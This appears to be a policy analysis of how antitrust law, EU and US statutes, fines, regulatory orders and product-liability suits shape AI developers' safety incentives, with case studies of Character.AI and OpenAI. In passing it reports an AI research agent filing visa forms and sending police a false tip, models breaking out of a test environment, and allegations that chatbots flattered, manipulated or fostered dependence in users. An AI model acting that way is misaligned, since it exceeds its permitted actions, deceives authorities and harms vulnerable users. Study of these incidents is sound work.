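A promise to rivals is more credible if it is public, specific and verifiable, but those qualities also make it better evidence of an agreement. Pachocki's proposal that each developer adopt the limits individually may reduce the risk, since section 1 covers agreements and not independent decisions. But the plaintiffs say that the four companies made their agreement through public statements of this kind.

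The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. In the two-firm game, each firm earns 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, so an expected antitrust cost above 1 for each firm would make racing better for both. Competition law also makes it hard to write a penalty for breach into the agreement, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts and a developer that broke one could keep its gains.

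### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would exempt some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. How much the exemption would help depends on what it covers. An exemption only for conversations about safety would let developers discuss a limit on new models, but they would still risk a lawsuit by adopting it. If the exemption covered any agreement that the firms called a safety measure, they could use it to delay products for commercial reasons.

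Politicians were already divided in September over whether to give AI developers an antitrust exemption. Some senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), and two Senate Republicans publicly opposed the idea on 15 September (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). The White House accord two weeks later relied on audits and oversight within each firm, which raise fewer antitrust questions than a shared limit on development.

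Legislation could avoid much of the antitrust problem. American firms may lawfully lobby together for a law that restricts them all, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its rivals. If Congress instead passed an antitrust exemption, developers could adjust an agreed limit as models changed without waiting for new legislation, but they would remain in charge of that limit.

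### Whom a limit would protect

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argue that such coordination protects leading firms from smaller rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept a role for structured safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic proposed a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's essay also gives the critics some support, since he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

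Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, but the economic argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If evaluators and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue from a firm with $50 billion in revenue and 10% from a firm with $200 million. The smaller firm might have to raise its prices or leave the market, even if its models posed little danger.

The form of the limit matters as much as its cost. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 150 on a capability test and a follower's scores 130. If the agreement lets each improve by 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind while the limit lasts. If it instead stops everyone at 150 until safeguards improve, the leader has to wait and the follower can catch up. A capability ceiling therefore favours smaller firms, unlike a limit on the rate of improvement, at least until the leader's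 larger safety team meets the conditions for going higher. Exempting developers whose models are well below the ceiling would also spare them most of the cost.

Defenders of coordination can reply that a small firm may cause as much harm as a large one if its model is equally dangerous. An exemption based on size alone would leave some dangerous models uncovered, and some customers would move to the exempt firms. The critics have a better case against rules that burden weak models than against rules that apply to any model above a dangerous level of capability.

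To distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, a competition authority would need to look at what the firms did during the delay. Prices alone would not be enough, because a cartel restricts supply to raise them, but a delay for safety could also raise them by leaving customers with fewer new models to choose from. If the firms moved staff and computing power into safety research and lifted the limit once their safeguards passed an agreed test, the limit probably served its stated purpose. The authority would have grounds for suspicion if safety spending stayed flat, profit margins rose and the firms kept finding reasons to extend the delay.

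The authority could also look at which developers gave something up. A leader that agreed to delay a model it could not yet build may have lost nothing, unlike one that postponed a finished model. Internal messages might show whether managers discussed risks or market share when they chose the threshold. Embedded evaluators could gather some of this evidence, but only if their terms let them see how a developer makes commercial decisions as well as how it tests models.

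## Statutes and fines: what the law can take from a developer

A developer that breaks a statute can lose money and, in Europe, the right to sell its model, while breaking a promise in the Paris Call risks only its reputation. Six laws are the most directly relevant to safety mechanisms.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Most they can take | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | Safeguards against fake intimate images of real people and against child abuse material | European AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2026 |
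| EU duties for general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most capable models, testing and reduction of serious risks | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
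| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | A suicide and self-harm protocol for companion chatbots, protections for minors | Injured people, through the courts | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
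| US Take It Down Act | Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 for platforms |

### Laws that require a safeguard

The European Union's ban on nudification systems, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, comes closest to ordering developers to keep a filter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Firms may no longer sell or launch a system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers a general image tool if the firm lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the tool without significant technical modification.

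The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems that detect abuse. Safeguards are adequate under the regulation if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The firm must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

Lacking a filter is itself the offence under this law, so a developer can't avoid liability by never building one. The law also refers to the state of the art, so one developer's progress can raise the legal standard for the others. In the two-firm game, the careful firm lost customers to the careless one, but under this law its better filter helps a regulator show that the careless firm could have done more.

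However, the ban covers only material that reveals intimate parts or depicts sexual activity. The regulation expressly excludes realistic images of partly nude people that do neither. Many of the pictures users got by telling Grok to "put her in a bikini" would therefore fall outside the ban, although other laws may apply to them.

Open-weight models are a harder case. If someone has to make significant technical changes to an image model before it will produce fake nudes, the original developer has probably not broken the ban, but the person who sells or launches the altered version has. Which corrections are reasonable under the regulation also depends partly on how the developer released its system, since a developer cannot recall downloaded files.

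California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, maintain a safety protocol, and protect minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. From July 2027, operators must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), lets anyone injured by a violation sue for damages and for a court order to stop it. Injured people can therefore enforce the law without waiting for an agency to act, but only if they know about the violation and can find a lawyer.

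The Take It Down Act applies only once an intimate image is online. People who post such images can face criminal penalties, and platforms must provide a way to report the images. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) confirms that the law covers AI-made images and that platforms must also remove known identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law applies to sites and apps that provide a forum for user content. A firm that ran both an image generator and a social network could comply by deleting each image on request while its generator kept producing new ones, which the victim would have to find and report one by one.

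The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broader but leave more of the detail to developers. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer can choose its methods, but the Commission can find them inadequate and ask the developer to do more.

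### Laws that hold a developer to its own policy

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require any particular refusal, filter or test.

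The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A developer that promises eight weeks of tests and does six breaks the law, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. But it also has a reason to make them vague, because the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation if it had promised "appropriate" tests and done three weeks of them.

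A developer can also withdraw a promise from its framework without any official's approval, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer that wants to shorten its tests must therefore announce a weaker policy or break the law. Before SB 53, it could have left the old policy on its website and ignored it.

The law protects employees who report dangers or violations, which makes a secret breach riskier. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

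SB 53 covers only catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured. It does not cover fake nudes or bad medical advice. But its definition of risk is stricter in one respect than the reasoning in some developers' frameworks. A developer can disregard dangerous information that the public can already get in similar form elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model, such as a rival's chatbot.

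New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the bill specifies only names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer that ignored it for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs.

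Legislators had considered much larger penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with a stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. That bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 started with a maximum penalty of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

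An amendment to New York's RAISE Act similarly lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker duties in the final law to pressure from the technology industry.

### Which fines could outweigh a large gain

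The next table applies Becker's condition, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain, to a hypothetical developer with €50 billion in annual turnover and a one-in-four chance of a penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | €3.5 billion | €875 million |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | €1.5 billion | €375 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 |
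| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Take It Down Act, one violation | $53,088 | $13,272 |

Only the two European penalties could outweigh a gain of hundreds of millions of dollars. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which ChatGPT's phone apps alone earn roughly every two and a half hours at their July 2026 rate of about $10 million a day. More inspections would not make up for this low maximum. Even if a developer were certain to be caught, the attorney general would have to prove more than 200 violations to outweigh a gain of $200 million.

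The European caps also have limits. At a one-in-four chance, the 7% cap outweighs a gain of up to 1.75% of turnover, and the 3% cap a gain of up to 0.75%. For an established developer, one filter is unlikely to matter that much. A struggling challenger might hope to increase its revenue by a tenth by dropping its restrictions, and even the largest possible fine would then be too small. (The fixed minimums of €35 million and €15 million help only against firms with turnover below €500 million.)

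The expected penalty also depends on the chance of detection. If regulators caught only one in fifty developers that secretly shortened their tests, the €1.5 billion maximum would amount to an expected penalty of €30 million. The caps are based on turnover in the previous financial year, so they also lag behind the gains of fast-growing firms. If a developer's turnover grew from €20 billion to €50 billion in a year, its 3% cap would be €600 million, or 1.2% of its current turnover.

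The total penalty under the Take It Down Act depends on how the FTC counts violations. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* gives the example of the FTC counting every impression of an image that a platform failed to remove. A picture viewed 20,000 times could then expose the platform to more than $1 billion in penalties. If the FTC counted the same picture once, the maximum would be $53,088. A platform that removes images on time owes nothing under either method, so the law could give it a strong reason to handle complaints well but no reason to restrict an image generator.

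These figures are maximums, and the penalty for a first or minor violation may be far lower. A developer may also comply for reasons other than the fine. A court ruling that it ignored its own safety policy could worry business customers and help people who are suing it.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

A developer can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and keep selling the product. An order to change or withdraw the product ends the gain from dropping a safeguard. It can also put all the income from the model at risk, even though dropping the safeguard would have added only a small part of that income.

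Suppose a chatbot earns €3 billion a year in profit in the EU, and dropping a filter would add €200 million a year. Withdrawing the chatbot for one month would cost the developer €250 million, more than it could gain from a year without the filter. The regulator would not have to work out the developer's gain, which only the developer knows well.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of turnover, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

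The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, similar powers over finished products such as chatbots and image tools. The AI Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. Grok falls into both categories. National authorities generally supervise products that one firm builds on another's model.

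If a firm ignores an order, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the firm's average daily income or turnover. For a firm with €50 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €6.8 million a day. The total grows with each day of delay, whereas a single fixed fine would give the firm a reason to keep selling until the fine was imposed.

Orders matter most for small firms. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A nudification app with €2 million in sales could be fined no more than €140,000, which might be less than a few months' profit. An order to take the app off the market would end all its European sales.

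These powers share a weakness with Ofcom's, since a firm may escape the worst penalty by agreeing to comply once it is under investigation. The firm can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The AI Office can also reject the offer if it would not ensure compliance, or fine the firm for the earlier breach. If the firm later breaks a binding commitment, the AI Office can fine it and reopen the case.

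A regulator may also hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day. A threat to withdraw a single feature is more believable. Turning off photo editing would hurt far fewer customers than turning off a whole chatbot, and it would still end the profit from making fake nudes.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give officials no comparable power to withdraw a dangerous model. The attorney general in either state can seek a modest penalty when a developer breaks a promise, but the developer can keep selling the model.

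### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The allegation concerns a promise that OpenAI itself wrote.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promised to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, which would determine the precautions it took. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models did not give a tier for any of the four dangers.

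OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control, even though OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment.

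OpenAI's answer is fairly strong on cyberattacks, where it published a serious assessment under a different name. It is weaker on loss of control if the older framework has no equivalent test. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that may not solve the problem, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments their frameworks call for, along with the results.

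Only California's attorney general can sue over the alleged violations, and no such case is publicly known. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, about seven hours of revenue from ChatGPT's phone apps. A penalty that small may also make enforcement less likely, because the attorney general may have better uses for a legal team.

The allegation does show one benefit of laws of this kind, which is that outsiders could compare OpenAI's published promise with its published results. A vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project less to check. If the attorney general does nothing, developers may learn that breaking a specific promise brings bad publicity but no further penalty. A lawsuit, however, may lead them to promise less.

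### The White House order to disclose incidents

In October 2026, the federal government also made a demand. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an Anthropic research agent had tried to fill in visa applications on State Department forms and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The incidents did little damage, but Anthropic told the authorities about them only months later. The company had apparently discovered them recently while searching old logs.

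The White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all known incidents of this type immediately and to help repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate for AI companies. The administration had previously called its requests voluntary, while strongly implying that it might restrict the products of companies that refused. For a developer about to release a model, the threat of such restrictions could matter more than SB 53's $1 million fine.

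The order covered incidents that SB 53 probably does not. Under the state law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A failed visa application and a false tip that police marked as spam seem to meet neither test.

But a duty to report known incidents can discourage a developer from looking for them. Anthropic found these incidents by searching its logs, which led to embarrassment and a government order. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Requiring regular searches as well, or penalizing a developer more heavily when outsiders discovered an incident first, would remove much of the advantage of not knowing.

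### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how they would change a developer's incentives.

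Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its main incentive would be the regulator's power to impose a block, so a developer would take precautions to the extent that it expected the regulator to use that power. Without a fixed standard, both developers and courts reviewing a block might find it hard to tell how much testing was enough.

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The developer could not earn anything from the model before approval, so thorough testing would become the quickest way to reach the market. This would reverse the usual incentive, in which every week of testing delays sales. It would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests. But if a developer did not need fresh approval to weaken a filter after release, it could seek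 approval with strict safeguards and relax them once customers complained.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making it more likely that someone would notice a shortened test. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so developers would pay for some of the harm others now bear. This liability might cover an agent that broke into another company's computers, but it would be less likely to cover a fake nude, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

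The same draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

### Compliance costs and relocation

Critics say safety laws produce paperwork without making anyone safer. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The EU acknowledged in its 2026 regulation that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the AI Act's burden "heavier than expected". The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December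 2027 or August 2028.

Legislators can reduce the compliance burden without abandoning the safeguards. The EU delayed the high-risk rules in the same regulation that banned nudification systems. New York aligned its law with California's, so developers can use much of the same paperwork in both states. Both states exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties, which spares small firms a fixed cost that would burden them most.

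The exemption for smaller companies may leave some dangerous models uncovered. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that it might need further legislation if these companies came to pose catastrophic risks. The EU's nudification ban has no such exemption, which makes sense because a small app can harm a victim as much as a large one.

Heavy penalties can also lead firms to block too much. A critic of the Take It Down Act told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms a strong incentive to remove anything that people complain about. A platform risks a $53,088 fine if it wrongly keeps an image but usually loses almost nothing if it wrongly deletes one, so false complaints could suppress lawful pictures. To limit this problem, the EU regulation excludes medical uses, images made with consent, and artistic nudes that do not realistically depict identifiable people. But a filter cannot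 easily tell whether the person in a photo has consented, so a cautious developer may refuse every request to make such an image.

Developers would gain little by moving their head offices to countries with weaker laws, because these laws depend mainly on where a firm does business. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The RAISE Act applies to models that a firm develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. To escape either law, a developer would also have to give up its customers in that market.

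Some developers might leave Europe, or release their newest models there later than elsewhere. A developer that earned €2 billion a year in Europe would not leave to avoid €50 million in compliance costs, but one that earned €20 million might. The threat to leave is therefore least convincing from the largest developers, which also have the most capable models. European customers would still be worse off if smaller firms left and competition weakened.

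The relocation argument is strongest for firms with no office or assets in Europe. An anonymous developer of a nudification app can keep accepting European users and ignore the fines, much as the unregulated firm did in the two-firm game. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach people through their services and what they had done to limit it. These companies have much to lose in Europe, and they can cut off an app whose owner regulators cannot find.

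## Lawsuits and liability

People harmed by a chatbot can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator to act. Character.AI and OpenAI provide the best evidence on whether such suits change what developers do, because families blame both companies' chatbots for teenagers' deaths.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families then accused the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm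 or violence.

Character.AI asked a federal court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The company might now have to hand over internal documents and defend its design to a jury, although the ruling did not establish that it had done anything wrong.

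The company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025, five months after the ruling, it announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its bots, though they could still create stories and videos. In January 2026, it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms.

Ending these conversations was a sacrifice for Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites company records showing 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The company therefore restricted about a tenth of these accounts, and probably a larger share of its users, since children often lie about their age.

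Besides the threat of damages, the company faced questions about safety from Senate Democrats and investigations by several states. But those states told the bankruptcy court that they began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death suit, so part of the pressure from officials also started with a lawsuit.

### Computing bills and legal bills

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". However, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the company's filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without legal trouble.

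Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the figures that Koebler took from Adams's declaration to the court. The table shows the 2026 totals as monthly averages.

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
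| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In 2026 computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month. Even if the company had matched its best month's revenue every month, it would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal costs. If August was a typical month, a loss of $9 million leaves at most about $4.8 million a month for lawyers, rent, marketing and everything else combined.

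The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI beyond its legal bills by deterring investors. Koebler argued that OpenAI and Anthropic also have very high costs but can repeatedly raise new money. An investor considering Character.AI would have had to account for damages of unknown size and the involvement of dozens of attorneys general. But the company would have struggled to find investors anyway, because its revenue in its best month covered little more than half of its computing and staff costs. Other developers could reasonably conclude from this case that lawsuits can destroy a financially weak company, but not that they would ruin a healthy one.

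### What is left for the claimants

Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the investment vehicle Smirks and Pangs won the platform in December with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The combined $44.7 million in cash equals about five months of the company's recent losses. The court planned to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

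Families with unpaid claims generally rank as unsecured creditors, who share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Suppose $30 million remains, suppliers and other creditors are owed $40 million, and ten families hold valid claims of $10 million each. The claims total $140 million, so each family gets about $2.1 million.

The families would also have trouble suing the new owner over old harms. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Such terms help a failing company find a buyer, whose money goes towards paying creditors. But they also allow a product to stay in use without its new owner being liable for past harms.

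Character.AI was thus close to being judgment-proof, and Shavell expected lawsuits to deter judgment-proof parties too little. Lawsuits deter even less if the people who made the early decisions have already been paid. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders, nearly three months before Garcia sued. Garcia also sued Google, which joined the settlement. A claimant who can hold a wealthy partner liable is more likely to collect, which gives the partner a reason to check a start-up's safeguards before doing business with it.

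The bankruptcy also put the company's safety promises in doubt. A coalition of state attorneys general warned that the company's restriction on minors was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They added that it covered only users the company correctly identified as minors, that teenagers could get around it, and that it did not apply to a feature called Stories. The states had tried to negotiate safety terms before the filing but "could not reach agreement", and only Kentucky had sued.

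The states won a concession in the sale. After 42 attorneys general objected to the transfer of private chats, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. This does not protect a 15-year-old whom the company had recorded as an adult. The buyer has promised to maintain high safety standards, but the platform was losing millions of dollars a month, which would give the buyer an obvious reason to restore whatever keeps people chatting.

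### The Raine family's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI is much better able to pay damages. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in San Francisco that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its suicide safeguards to keep users engaged.

The Raines allege in their complaint that older guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI instead told the model not to change the subject or end the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI also removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics and told the model to take care in risky situations. According to the complaint, their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April.

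Even if the instructions changed as the Raines describe, OpenAI's motive would still be in dispute. A flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, so a developer could instruct a model to stay in the conversation for safety reasons. But that instruction also keeps people using the product. Internal messages from the time would help a jury decide which reason mattered, and the prospect of disclosing such messages may deter a developer as much as the damages do.

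In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use by evading safeguards and using the service as a minor without a parent's consent.

OpenAI had meanwhile strengthened its safeguards. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's protections could become less reliable in long conversations. About five weeks later it introduced parental controls, which could alert parents if a teenager whose account was linked to theirs seemed in acute distress. It also began passing sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and later added software that estimates a user's age.

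The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but again it was not the only pressure. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and other chatbot companies about their effects on children, and a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents. Customers, meanwhile, were pressing for looser restrictions. When Altman announced the adult mode that OpenAI later abandoned, in October, he wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

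A $10 million verdict would cost OpenAI about one day's revenue from ChatGPT's phone apps. If weakening safeguards brought in an extra $300 million a year, it would remain profitable unless OpenAI expected it to lead to at least 30 more verdicts of that size each year. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the number of cases, unless a jury adds large punitive damages.

### Thirteen complaints in two days

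The number of lawsuits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from individuals or their families, and one from a mother who proposed a class action over the collection of children's data.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the four individual plaintiffs alongside other lawyers, had already helped bring a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times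 in three sessions. A filter for direct statements about suicide could easily miss such conversations. If the family wins, developers may need to monitor where long conversations are heading, which costs more than filtering and may interrupt many harmless discussions of philosophy.

Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Tech Justice Law expects the new cases to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which coordinates many of the earlier suits in San Francisco. Coordination lets the families share much of the cost of gathering evidence and arguing common legal points. It also increases the risk to OpenAI, because one ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product could affect many claims at once.

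The eight states, which include Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They allege that it knew from its own staff that the products were dangerous, rushed from one release to the next without enough testing, and designed models to flatter users and make them dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims.

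By accusing OpenAI of misleading the public, the states can avoid some of the difficulties that families face, because they generally need to show that a safety claim was deceptive, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a developer could respond to such a suit by promising less instead of improving safety. The states rely partly on OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfil, and a rival that never made such a pledge would be harder to accuse.

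### Meta's settlement over teenagers

In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI. They note that many of the new claims resemble those Meta had just resolved. In both sets of cases, the states accuse the company of overstating its product's safety, encouraging dependence and mishandling children's data.

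The settlement is evidence that states can get one of the world's richest companies to settle over harm to teenagers, which gives AI developers a reason to take similar suits seriously. Developers cannot tell from it whether they would lose in court, because a settlement creates no precedent and a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Meta's networks mostly show teenagers what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes the words itself. That may make the chatbot's developer easier to hold responsible for a harmful message. But someone who sues over the effects of social media can draw on many more years of research than someone who sues over a chatbot.

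### Product, cause and immunity

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas and expression were not a product. It treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles both the book and the software.

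Conway handled this problem in Garcia's case by separating the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. A plaintiff can more easily challenge the lack of an age check, for example, than a chatbot's opinion about death. If other courts do the same, developers will have a strong reason to add age checks, parental alerts and limits on long sessions, but a weaker reason to improve individual answers. If courts instead treat all output as protected speech, even design claims may become harder to win, because many depend on what the chatbot said.

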